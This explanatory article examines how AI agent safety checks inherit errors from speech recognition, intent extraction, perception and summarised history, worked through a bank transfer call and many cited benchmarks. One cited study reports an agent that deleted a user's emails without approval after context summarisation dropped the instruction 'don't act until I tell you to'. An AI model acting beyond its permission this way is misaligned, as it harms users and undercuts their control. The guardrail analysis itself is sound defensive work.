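# Safety checks that rely on uncertain inputs: handling speech, intent and perception errors in AI agent pipelines

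## How a safety check inherits errors from earlier components

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf, for example by sending a payment, editing a file or steering a robot. Many agents are chains of components, in which one turns speech or images into text or labels, another infers what the user wants, and another proposes an action. Before the action goes ahead, a safety check, or guardrail, compares it with a rule and allows, changes, delays or blocks it. The components whose outputs the check relies on are upstream of it. The check usually receives only their outputs, not the original audio or images, so it can apply its rule correctly to wrong information.

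*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has a simple guardrail that intercepts each tool call before it runs. A tool call is a structured request to other software, such as "transfer 900 to this account". Based on the agent's plan and the call's arguments, the guardrail passes the call, blocks it or sends back a correction. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. A guardrail like this cannot catch an argument that is false but well formed and consistent with the plan.

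### One phone call

In a hypothetical example, a bank's phone agent verifies the caller only for transfers above 1,000 dollars. A caller says, "Please send nineteen hundred to my sister." The speech recogniser (ASR), which turns audio into text, outputs "nine hundred". The next component identifies the intent (what the user wants done) and the slots (the details the action needs). It correctly identifies the intent as a transfer, but fills the amount slot with 900. The check compares 900 with the 1,000 limit and allows the transfer without verification.

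Only the speech recogniser makes a mistake, but the bank sends the wrong sum and skips the verification that the caller's request should have triggered. A second check that reads the same transcript would also accept 900 as the amount.

Word error rate (WER), the usual measure of a recogniser, barely reflects how this error affected the check. WER is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words actually spoken. One wrong word in seven gives a WER of 14%. If the caller had spoken fifty words, the same error would have given a WER of 2%, but the result at the check would have been the same.

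*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial on a hazard analysis method, treats every controller, human or software, as working from a "process model", a picture of the controlled process built from feedback. If that picture is wrong, incomplete or out of date, an accident can follow even though the decision rule is sound and no part has broken.

### Which systems have this structure

Voice agents are the obvious case. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, notes that they already move money, refill prescriptions and dispatch help on live phone lines. Many are cascades, which transcribe the audio and then work from the transcript alone. In an audio-native system, the model that chooses the action receives the audio itself. Mangla counts a product as a cascade if it sends a transcript to a text model for its tool calls, regardless of what its maker calls it.

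An audio-native design removes the handover from a speech recogniser to the model, but the model can still get a number wrong. In *Auto Review* (2025), a study of information extraction from phone conversations, researchers gave call recordings directly to Gemini 1.5, a model now several generations old. It added zeros and dropped digits in long values, much as speech recognisers did. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, therefore goes too far when it treats upstream recognition errors as irrelevant once the model receives raw audio.

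Language-model agents that don't process audio have the same weakness. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes chains of such agents in which a wrong fact or unit error enters early, later agents treat it as true and reuse it, and the error grows.

In robots and vehicles, perception is another source of error. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) puts a deterministic check between a language-model planner and a team of robots. Before each step, the check confirms, among other things, that the robot has the required skill, that the step comes next in the workflow, and that any value the step needs is available and valid. One such value is a rover's destination, which comes from a drone's perception. If the drone identifies the wrong place but the coordinates are valid, none of these conditions would catch the error.

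The errors discussed here mostly have ordinary causes, such as a bad phone line, a rare surname or a file that a colleague edited. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, for instance with audio built to fool a speech recogniser. That is a related but separate problem, because attackers adapt to the defence.

### Four ways error arrives

Earlier components can cause errors in a safety check by passing on a wrong value, leaving out evidence or discarding alternatives. The check may also rely on a history that has been reset or is out of date. These problems need different remedies, so a better recogniser may fix a wrong amount but won't update an out-of-date file.

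The bank call is an example of a wrong value. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, a developer's white paper, with "transfer 100" in place of "transfer 1000". *From Text to Voice* (2026) classifies such failures as a type of tool-call error in which the agent picks the right tool and fields but fills a field with misheard content.

The harm from a speech recognition error depends heavily on which word is wrong. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) took 210 requests and made one edit at a time to each transcript, so that every comparison held the request and the number of errors fixed. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, changing "the" to "a" doesn't affect the action, but changing 22 to 32 does. Edits to incidental words reduced the rate of correct tool calls by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9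 points for numbers and 25.7 for negations. They also ran three real recognisers on 594 utterances, with word error rates between 6.3% and 8.1%, and correct calls fell from 82.3% to between 71.9% and 74.9%. The speech was synthetic and English, so the exact losses may not carry over to a bank's phone line. The ranking of error types is more reliable, since it was the same with a second language model.

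A bad transcript usually doesn't look bad. In *REMORA*, a paper on a voice-based memory assistant, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to recordings of read speech. Word error rate climbed from 5.70% to 10.58%, but the share of dropped words never rose above 0.27%. The recogniser mostly produced wrong words instead of leaving gaps, so the transcript was "fluent, confident and wrong". *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that many substituted words made sense in context and sounded like the originals. Even the best transcript in that study had two wrong place names, and the study's authors doubt that a human reviewer would spot such errors. A rule that checks only the amount has less information than that reviewer.

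Evidence that an earlier component drops is harder to notice, because the check's input has no field for it. Suppose the bank's caller asks for nine hundred and the amount is transcribed correctly, but a second voice in the room coaches every answer. Mangla points out that US guidance on elder fraud treats a coaching voice as a red flag. But in Mangla's tests, the transcript dropped 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. In another test call, a customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps nearby, and the transcript includes only the agreement.

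Passing the evidence on may still not prevent an unsafe action. All four leading audio-native systems in that test identified the monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway.

An earlier component can also discard the right answer before it reaches the check. A speech recogniser typically proposes several candidate transcripts and ranks them. In the bank call, it might have given "nine hundred" a score of 0.55 and "nineteen hundred" 0.42 (invented figures). If it passes on only the top candidate, the check receives 900 with no sign that a close second was above the limit. Keeping the full list helps only if it includes the correct transcript. As *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) points out, re-ranking cannot recover a missing candidate.

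Researchers report an "oracle" error rate, the rate a system would reach if it always picked the best candidate transcript on its list. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, calculates this rate from the best of five candidates. The language models in that study could also write corrections that were not on the list, so the oracle rate did not limit them, but they had to guess what the speaker said without access to the audio. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a sign of uncertainty is lost between two components, later human oversight cannot restore it.

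A safety check can also inherit errors from the agent's record of earlier transfers. Suppose the bank's limit applies per day, but the agent keeps a separate running total for each call. If a caller sends 600, gets disconnected and calls back, the total restarts at zero, and the check allows another 600 even if the two transfers together exceed the daily limit.

Language-model agents routinely lose history because the software replaces a conversation with a summary when it outgrows the space a model can take in. A safety check that looks for the user's permission in the summarised conversation inherits the summary's omissions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, it deleted emails without approval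 in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three was missing after the first summary and about two in three after the tenth. The agent's goal and progress survived because it could re-read them from its files. Physical systems can lose history too. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the test car in the 2018 Tempe crash discarded a pedestrian's tracking history when it reclassified her.

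An agent's history can also be complete but out of date. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had an agent read a shop's settings file, which gave free shipping on orders of 100 or more. They then lowered the threshold to 50 without telling the agent and asked whether an order of 60 qualified. The agent said it did not. In a set of 40 similar tasks, three current models answered only 15 to 24 correctly. Telling the models only that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31, which still left many errors. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) shows that unannounced changes lead tool-using agents to act on the wrong target, which is serious when the agent can transfer money or delete records.

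The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is probably the most expensive example of a stale fact. When the lander's legs deployed during descent, vibration most likely produced a momentary touchdown signal. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the software stored that signal and would have cut the engines when the touchdown logic switched on at an altitude of 40 metres. Thomas uses the case to argue that every component performed exactly as designed. According to the testimony, however, the software was supposed to ignore early touchdown signals, and the programmers had not implemented that properly. On either account, cutting the engines would have been correct if the lander had touched down, but the signal was false.

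New input can correct some inherited errors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models automated vehicles by assuming that an upstream error passes to the next module immediately and that its influence then decays exponentially as new sensor data overrides the old. One parameter sets how strongly the error passes on, and another sets how fast its influence fades. The assumption of decay is plausible for a camera that delivers many frames a second, but it fits poorly when a caller states an amount only once or when software stores a signal and never re-examines it.

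### What a lost word costs

A small sum shows how upstream error changes the performance of a check. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a check catches 95% of forbidden requests when the decisive word survives transcription, and 20% when it does not, because other words sometimes give the request away. If the word survives 90% of the time, the check catches

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875,

or 87.5%. Misses rise from 5% to 12.5%. A team that tested the check on typed text would have measured the 5%.

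Of those 12.5 points, 8 come from lost words (0.1 × 0.8) and 4.5 from the check's own mistakes (0.9 × 0.05). Even a check that made no mistakes on correct transcripts would therefore miss 8% of forbidden requests. With the existing check, misses would fall to 6.5% if the words survived transcription 98% of the time.

The 90% has to be the rate for the decisive words in forbidden requests, and an average over all speech may overstate it. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe spoken dialogue, tested two speech recognisers and found that both had noticeably higher word error rates on self-harm content than on most other unsafe categories. If the decisive words survived recognition in only 80% of such requests, the check in the example would miss one in five. The 20% can also change. *AudioGuard* (2026), a safety system for audio, trained its text filter on sentences that had been converted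 to speech and transcribed back into text. The filter's accuracy on spoken content improved, probably because the training data contained the kind of distorted wording it would receive in use.

### False passes, false alarms and confidence

A check produces a false pass when it allows an action the rule forbids, and a false alarm when it stops or delays an action the rule permits. Errors in earlier components can cause both. If a caller asks to pay nine hundred and the speech recognizer transcribes this as "nineteen hundred", the check delays a legitimate payment even though it applies its rule correctly.

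"Trust the input" is the simplest policy, and it results in the 12.5% above. Current voice agents lean towards it. Across 28 audio-native systems, Mangla found that when the sound of a call required protective action, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, while on clean calls they over-reacted 12% of the time. These systems were agents choosing actions, not separate safety checks. Part of the gap comes from the test design, because the words always pointed to the routine action, but all 28 systems erred in the same direction.

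A rule to block when unsure works only if the check receives some sign of doubt. In the bank call, it receives only the figure 900. Even when doubt is flagged, blocking can stop many legitimate requests. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 transfer calls a day, of which 20 are forbidden, and the rule stops 15% of honest callers. It would hold up 147 people to prevent at most the two or three false passes implied by the 12.5% miss rate. The bank might accept that for large transfers, but probably not for small ones. In other settings blocking is itself dangerous, as when a car brakes hard in fast traffic or an emergency line declines to send an ambulance.

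Raising the threshold at which a check intervenes makes it miss more harmful inputs but flag fewer safe ones. In the white paper by Ranjan and colleagues, a threshold of 0.10 missed 1.55% of malicious clips and flagged 0.45% of safe ones, while a threshold of 0.70 missed 5.56% and flagged none. The clips were recorded in a studio, and the paper gives two different miss rates for its default setting, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

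To do better than either blanket rule, the check needs a measure of how far to trust each input. Confidence is the number that a component attaches to its answer; the recogniser might attach 90% to "nine hundred". A component is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is still wrong. A recogniser can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about the words that matter most. For example, it might attach 90% to every word but be right on 97% of everyday words and only 69% of amounts. If amounts make up a quarter of the test words, its overall accuracy is exactly 90%, and the bank cannot tell from that figure that the recogniser is overconfident about transfer amounts.

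A speech recogniser's confidence score estimates whether it heard a word correctly, but a bank's check depends on the probability that the request exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the recogniser is 90% confident in a transcript that puts the request below it. The remaining doubt doesn't affect the check if the alternative transcript is "nine hundred and five", which is also under the limit, but if it is "nineteen hundred", there is up to a one-in-ten chance that the check will approve a forbidden request.

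A component's calibration holds for the kind of cases it was measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the component now processes. Jawaid and colleagues tested the same speech recognition model, with the same settings, on two standard sets of read speech. Word error rate was 5.70% on the first set and 12.33% on the second, which had harder speakers and recording conditions. A light echo alone, like that of an ordinary room, raised the rate from 5.70% to 10.03%. They transcribed under half of the planned material, in contiguous blocks rather than random samples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but this is unlikely to explain a doubling. A bank that calibrated its recogniser on headset recordings and then took calls from speakerphones in kitchens could expect this kind of increase in errors, even though the transcripts would read as smoothly as before.

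## Tracing and measuring the errors that reach the check

Published word error rates won't tell a bank how often its safety check works from wrong information. The bank has to find that out for its own calls, and for the particular facts its rule uses. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every fact the rule needs, including those its wording takes for granted.
2. For each fact, find the components that supply or alter it.
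3. Ask what those components have no way to report.
4. Measure how often each fact is wrong or missing when it reaches the check.

Suppose the bank must verify the caller once the day's transfers exceed 1,000 dollars. The rule as written requires two numbers, the amount of this transfer and the total already sent today. It also depends on the unstated assumptions that the money is going to the payee the caller named, that the caller agreed to the final terms, and that nobody is telling the caller what to say. A human clerk would notice most problems of this kind without written instructions, but a software check covers only the facts someone listed for it.

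### Where a fact can change on its way

Several components besides the speech recogniser handle the amount before it reaches the check. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictation to eleven recognisers and sorted every error by where it appeared: in recognising words, in formatting them, in handling languages, or in audio that never reached the recogniser. Audio goes missing because many systems include a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether a stretch of sound contains speech. When the team put one in front of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, and let it discard whatever it classified as silence, the word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A bank with this fault might gain nothing from buying a better recogniser, because the discarded audio still wouldn't reach it.

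When set to English only, three of the systems also lost the non-English part of a two-language recording 86% to 99% of the time. If a caller switched to Spanish to state the amount, such a system might omit it entirely. Tracing is also limited when an outside company runs the recogniser. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a missing word could have been lost in the company's speech detection or in its model, and a customer can't tell which. The bank then has to treat the whole service, with the bank's own settings, as one component.

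The amount can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. If a caller says "seventeen hundred, no, eighteen hundred", the component that fills the amount slot could still pick the first number.

Listing the situations that could have produced a single output helps show what a component can't report. Suppose the transcript reads "yes" after the agent asks whether to send the money. The check receives the same word whether the caller was agreeing, answering someone else in the room, repeating what a second voice told them to say, or just showing that they were listening. It would also receive "yes" if the recogniser wrote the word when nobody spoke.

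Some of these confusions already show up in tests. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that negotiate freight prices. When the simulated trucking company said "ok" while the agent was still talking, two cascades took this as acceptance and registered an agreement in 5 of 30 calls. GPT-Live, an audio-native model from OpenAI, never did. The counts are small and come from default settings. An agent that moves money shouldn't treat a mere acknowledgment as consent, but a check that receives only the word "ok" can't distinguish between them.

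### Evidence that a transcript leaves out

VoxParity, the benchmark behind Mangla's figures on second voices and background sounds, tests how agents act when the right action depends on the sound of a call. It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency lines. The caller's words are fixed in each scenario, and nearly all scenarios have two or more audio versions that differ only in how the caller sounds or what else is audible. The right action usually changes with the version. For example, a request to place a bet is routine from an adult, but if the voice is a child's, the agent should suspend the bet and verify the caller's age. A program scores the agent by comparing its tool call with the correct one, so scoring doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

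Mangla compared the 28 audio-native systems with a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the call and a text model chose the action. When the sound required protective action, the cascade carried out the routine request in 58% of calls, compared with 41% for the audio-native systems. It also over-reacted on 15% of clean calls, compared with 12% for the audio-native systems. A text-only safety check has roughly the same problem as the cascade, because nearly all the second voices are lost before the check runs.

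Mangla tested the 23 audio-native systems that can also read text, comparing each system's choices on the call audio with its choices on an exact transcript. Using the audio reduced unsafe routine actions by only 12 percentage points and left over-reactions unchanged.

A good score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a system uses what it hears. It may have guessed from the words, or it may be cautious with everyone. Mangla's "words-only null test" is meant to rule this out. Each system handles the same calls twice, once as audio and once as an exact transcript, and the change in its score shows what the audio added. The cascade does the same. Its text model never hears anything, so its score can change only because of transcription, for instance when Whisper drops a word. The test subtracts that change:

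gain = (system on audio − system on transcript) − (cascade on audio − cascade on transcript).

A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero after correcting for testing many systems at once. Eleven of the 23 systems passed. Of the seven commercial live-conversation agents that could be tested, only one passed. Three systems failed despite being more accurate than the cascade, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that they were listening.

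The test assumes that, when the input changes from transcript to audio, a system that ignored the sound would lose or gain as much as the cascade does. This assumption is reasonable but hard to verify, because the systems contain different models. Passing shows only that the sound affects the agent's actions, and an agent can pass while still making many unsafe choices.

The most useful result for someone building a check may be that systems handle sound better when written rules tell them what to do about it. Eighteen of the 23 systems did better than the words alone would explain on scenarios whose instructions stated the rule, but only one did on scenarios that left it unstated. The scenarios differed in other ways too, but when Mangla added the missing rules for two models, correct actions rose by 17 points in both. Perfect hearing would have gained the four leading systems only 4 points,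 compared with 28 from always choosing the right action. So a bank that replaces its cascade with an audio-native agent, or gives the check access to the audio, should also write down how to handle a transfer when there is a coaching voice in the audio.

The percentages probably won't carry over to real calls. Nearly all the voices were synthetic, and 298 of the 309 scored calls used the same one. Most of the clips had no human rating. A Gemini model approved them instead, and it agreed with people only a third of the time in a comparison on 61 clips. The human reference group was about 20 unpaid volunteers, one of whom supplied 23% of the answers. They carried out the routine request in 18% of protective calls and over-reacted on 21% of clean ones, but they hadn't seen the written policies and had been told that the voice decides the right move. They are therefore a weak standard for what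 a trained call handler would do. The loss of second voices is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on how convincingly a synthetic voice sobs, though it probably depends on how loud the second voice is.

### Error rates for amounts and names

When the evidence does fit into a transcript, the bank can measure how often the transcript is wrong. The closest published figures for the bank call come from the freight negotiations. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same 47 recordings, in telephone audio format, to all three agents. The two cascades had word error rates of 6.03% and 4.93%, but error rates on amounts of 13.01% and 12.61%. GPT-Live's rates were 1.47% on words and 2.86% on amounts. One person recorded all the lines, in Spanish. Both cascades also used the same recogniser, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. But in all three systems, the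 error rate on amounts was about twice the overall word error rate or higher.

Speech recognisers can also get amounts wrong by large factors. *SpeakPay* (2026), a study of spoken payments in Nepali, found that the most common mistake was a missing or extra zero, such as 50000 for 5000. The recogniser got no numbers exactly right before its developers adapted it to payments, and 73.9% of them afterwards. An extra zero would tend to cause a false alarm at the bank's check, and a missing zero a false pass.

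Names may be harder still. *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents that collect details from callers, reports how often an agent gets an item right in all three attempts. The rate was 46.7% for phone numbers and 3.3% for made-up names. Made-up names are a severe test because an agent can't rely on having seen them before, but a bank's customers do pay people with unusual surnames.

*VoiceCodeBench* (2026) proposes scoring whether the exact value is preserved. For a safety check, the bank also has to count how often an error moves the amount across the limit, and in which direction.

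As an invented example, suppose the bank labels 1,000 transfer calls by hand, 200 of them for amounts above the limit, and finds that the recogniser got 13% of amounts wrong in both groups. That makes 26 wrong amounts among the large transfers and 104 among the small ones. If 8 of the 26 were recognised as below the limit, the check skipped verification for 4% of the callers it should have verified. If 20 of the 104 were recognised as above it, 2.5% of callers with small transfers were verified unnecessarily. The other 102 errors made no difference to the check, although the bank would still have sent the wrong sum. The recogniser's error rate is therefore 13% for the payment system, but at the check it causes a false-pass rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

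### Weighting errors by their consequences

Many checks depend on several values at once, and a mistake in one can be much worse than a mistake in another. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, built this into a score. They took about 1,000 radio messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport and labelled each with an action type, such as "hold" or "taxi", and the critical slots for that action. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it matters if a system gets each kind of detail wrong. An aircraft's callsign received a weight of 1.00, a runway 0.95 and a radio frequency 0.30. The score for a message is

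score = r × (total weight of the correct slots) ÷ (total weight of all critical slots).

The factor r is 1 if the system identifies the right action type. Otherwise, r is 0 for a high-risk action such as "hold", 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. The final result is the average over all messages.

An instruction to contact another controller, for example, has three critical slots, weighted 1.00 for the callsign, 0.30 for the frequency and 0.25 for the controller's name. A system that gets only the frequency wrong scores 1.25 ÷ 1.55, or 0.81. If it gets only the callsign wrong, it scores 0.55 ÷ 1.55, or 0.35, because the wrong aircraft may act on the instruction. If it gets all three slots right but mistakes the message for a different kind of action, it scores 0.4.

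GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 on clean written transcripts, but only 0.01 to 0.07 on the output of each of five speech recognisers. Chang and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which gives credit only if the action type and every critical slot are right. That score fell from 0.16 to 0.00 with every recogniser.

These figures are weak evidence of what a good system could do today. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones did much better on the clean transcripts, with a best score of 0.69 and a best strict score of 0.42. The recognisers were off-the-shelf versions of Whisper and wav2vec2, not adapted to the clipped speech and jargon of aviation radio. Spelling may also explain some of the collapse, since the scoring required more than 90% of an entity's text to match. A recogniser that identified a callsign correctly but wrote it in an unexpected form could have lost credit.

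With the four Whisper versions, the model scored between 0.37 and 0.43 for recognising action types, close to its 0.42 on clean text. Its importance-weighted score for extracting details fell from 0.61 to between 0.12 and 0.18. The system still recognised taxi instructions about as often, but it lost the aircraft and the route. A bank that tested only whether its agent recognises transfer requests would miss this kind of failure.

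The weights are better suited to comparing recognisers than to evaluating a safety check. A "give way" instruction has two critical slots, the callsign (1.00) and the other vehicle (0.65), so a system that names the wrong vehicle still scores 0.61, even though a correct callsign doesn't make it any safer for the pilot to give way to the wrong vehicle. The strict score, restricted to the slots that the check's rule uses, is more relevant to a check.

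### Why the word error rate can stay flat

Noise can make an agent's output much less safe while barely changing the word error rate. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic medical scribe on 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of speech. Whisper transcribed each consultation, and a language model turned the transcript into a structured note. The team then added noise to the same recordings and ran them again with everything else unchanged. A second language model compared each note with facts that physicians had checked and rated it from 1 to 5, with ratings of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

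| Recording | Word error rate | Consultations with a negation error | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5% | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| Mild background noise (15 dB) | 17.3% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Strong background noise (5 dB) | 20.6% | 39.7% | 40.4% |

A negation error turns a negative statement into a positive one, or the reverse. One patient said they didn't see a circular rash, but the noisy transcript left out the "don't". *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found the same error in ordinary British conversation, where "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

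These reversals barely change the word error rate because they involve so few words. Under strong noise, 56 more consultations had a negation error than on clean audio. At a typical 150 words a minute, 52 hours of speech contain about 470,000 words. If each reversal changed one word, all 56 would raise the word error rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The rest of the four-point rise came from errors in other words, many of them harmless.

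Negation errors don't fully explain the rise in unsafe notes, which doubled from 37 to 74 under mild noise even though only three more consultations had a negation error. Jiang and colleagues show that other small changes can also have large effects, such as "hours" becoming "days" or "flights of stairs" becoming "steps". The total may also hide changes in which words are wrong, because noise can correct a trivial word in one place and corrupt an important one in another. The doubling is harder to dismiss than the small differences between rows, which deserve little weight because the unsafe rate dipped to 25.7% at a noise level between the two in the table.

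Severe transcription failures are easy to notice from the word error rate. When the background noise was other people talking, at the strongest level, the rate rose to 54.7% and 91.5% of the notes were unsafe. The rate gives no such warning when a single "don't" disappears from an otherwise good transcript.

As a partial remedy, the team also required the language model to quote the transcript in support of each safety-relevant statement, and a program deleted any quotation that wasn't in the transcript. Under strong background noise, unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5%. This method removes things the language model made up, but it can't help the patient with the rash, because the transcript itself contains the false statement. A bank's check that requires a quotation for the amount has the same weakness.

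### Cascades and speech-to-speech systems

A builder may want to avoid transcription errors by dropping the transcript. *EVA-Bench* offers the most direct comparison of systems with and without one. Its simulated callers rebook flights, deal with human resources departments and ask for IT support, and an agent completes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. The researchers tested seven cascades, two hybrids and three speech-to-speech systems, in which one model takes in audio and answers in audio. They repeated 90 of the scenarios with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise, and with both.

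With the accent, the cascades' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst case. None of the speech-to-speech systems became significantly less accurate. Noise lowered the cascades' scores by 10 points and the speech-to-speech systems' scores by 4. With accent and noise together, the cascades lost 19 points on average, while the average for the speech-to-speech systems stayed within 5 points of its clean level.

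The cascades seem to fail tasks because they mistranscribe key details such as names, dates and codes. Across the seven cascades, the share of these details transcribed correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of the details right completed 37% of tasks, while the others completed 60%. Seven systems is a small sample, and the same pattern would appear if companies with good recognisers also used good language models. But the result fits the air-traffic study, where errors also appeared first in the key details.

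This is decent evidence that speech-to-speech systems hear accented and noisy callers more reliably, but not that they are safer. On clean audio, the best cascade and the best speech-to-speech system both completed 74% of tasks, and the weakest speech-to-speech system completed 35%. The speech-to-speech systems also broke the company's policies in more conversations, by about 25 percentage points on average. *EVA-Bench* notes that this may be partly because they finished more conversations and so had more chances to break a rule. Some cascades also handled accents and noise nearly as well as the speech-to-speech systems. Changing the architecture might reduce the bank's errors in the amount, but the bank would still have to measure them.

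### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio. Early measurements focused on Whisper. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented content, and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. They found more invented content in recordings with long pauses. In 2025, Barański and colleagues ran Whisper on clips that contained no speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them.

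Newer work shows that other recognisers also invent text, and on real speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people listen to clips from company earnings calls and mark every word that had no counterpart in the sound. All seven recognisers they tested invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The team had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so those rates don't describe normal use. On ordinary test sets, *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports invented text in only about 0.01% of English samples for a range of recent models, and in up to 1.8% of samples that mix languages. The rate on a bank's phone line probably falls between those for ordinary test sets and those in *HALAS*, depending on how much silence, hold music and cross-talk the line carries.

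The words a speech recogniser invents matter as much as how often it invents them. In *HALAS*, the most common inventions included "okay", "yeah", "yes" and "thank you". These would be harmless in most transcripts, but an invented "yes" authorises a payment if the agent has just asked whether to send 900 dollars and the caller has said nothing. Word error rate is also a poor guide to invented text, since some appeared in clips with error rates as low as 6.25%. Automatic detection isn't reliable enough either. The best detector *HALAS* tested on Whisper caught 58% of the transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

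Part of the explanation is that a recogniser also predicts which words are likely to come next. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe invented text as one result of a wider failure, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the text. They caused this failure in two recognisers on nearly every utterance by skipping the last block of the sound-processing network, while skipping middle blocks had little effect. They regard the failure as a precondition for invented text, not a full explanation of it.

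Recognisers can also mishandle unclear speech without flagging it. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* counted 69 passages that its authors could not make out. The recogniser wrote something for 57 of them and skipped the other 12, and the transcript did not mark any of them as unclear. A bank can easily test for this by playing silence, line noise and mumbling to its agent straight after the confirmation question and counting how often the check receives a "yes".

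### Callers whom the recogniser serves badly

An average error rate can also hide large differences between callers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that in a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems handled the sound rather than from word choice.

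Recognisers have improved since then, but the differences remain. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested products from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Average word error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Amazon's error rates ranged from 7% to 13% across the four groups. IBM's were 21% for both white and African American speakers but 35% for Mexican American speakers, so a bank that compared only the first two groups could have concluded that IBM's product had no gap.

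Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether newer speech recognisers are narrowing the gap in error rates between accents. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and compared the error rate for standard American or British English with that for the worst-recognised accent in each dataset. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those the recogniser that did best on the accent still had a gap of 10 points. Because the comparison uses the worst-recognised accent, it overstates the gap for most other speakers.

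Some accents also did much worse with a later recogniser than with an earlier one, by as much as 65 points. The 16 systems come from different companies, so a customer of one company should not expect a drop like this from a routine update. The result is still a good reason to repeat the measurements for each group whenever the recogniser changes.

All of these are gaps in word error rate. The gap on amounts could be larger or smaller, so the bank needs enough labelled calls from each group to measure it. An overall error rate of 13% on amounts could mean 11% for nine callers in ten and 31% for the rest. The check would then protect the accounts of those remaining customers much less well, and they would also have to correct the agent more often.

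### The bank call, fact by fact

To get its own figures, the bank has to record exactly what the check received on each call. Someone who hasn't seen that record then listens to the audio and writes down each fact on the list, and the bank compares the two. It should split the results by accent, type of phone line and size of transfer. Calls near or above the limit are rare in a random sample, so the bank should collect extra ones. It needs more of these calls to detect rarer failures.

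Until then, published results can serve as a rough guide to what to measure first. The rates below come from other languages, tasks and systems, so they are less useful for estimating risk.

| Fact | Where the check gets it | Error rate measured elsewhere | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of this transfer | Speech detector, recogniser and slot filler | About 13% of amounts in two cascades, where 5% to 6% of words were wrong (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | A large transfer skips verification, or a small one triggers it |
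| Total already sent today | The agent's record of earlier calls | No comparable figure; compare the record with the bank's ledger | A caller exceeds the daily limit after the total restarts |
| Payee | Recogniser, then a search of the caller's contacts | Made-up names right in three attempts out of three only 3.3% of the time (*τ-Elicitation*) | The check approves a payment to the wrong person |
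| Whether the caller said "send" or "don't send" | Recogniser | A negation error in 19% of clean consultations and 40% of noisy ones (Jiang and colleagues) | A transfer goes ahead after the caller cancelled it |
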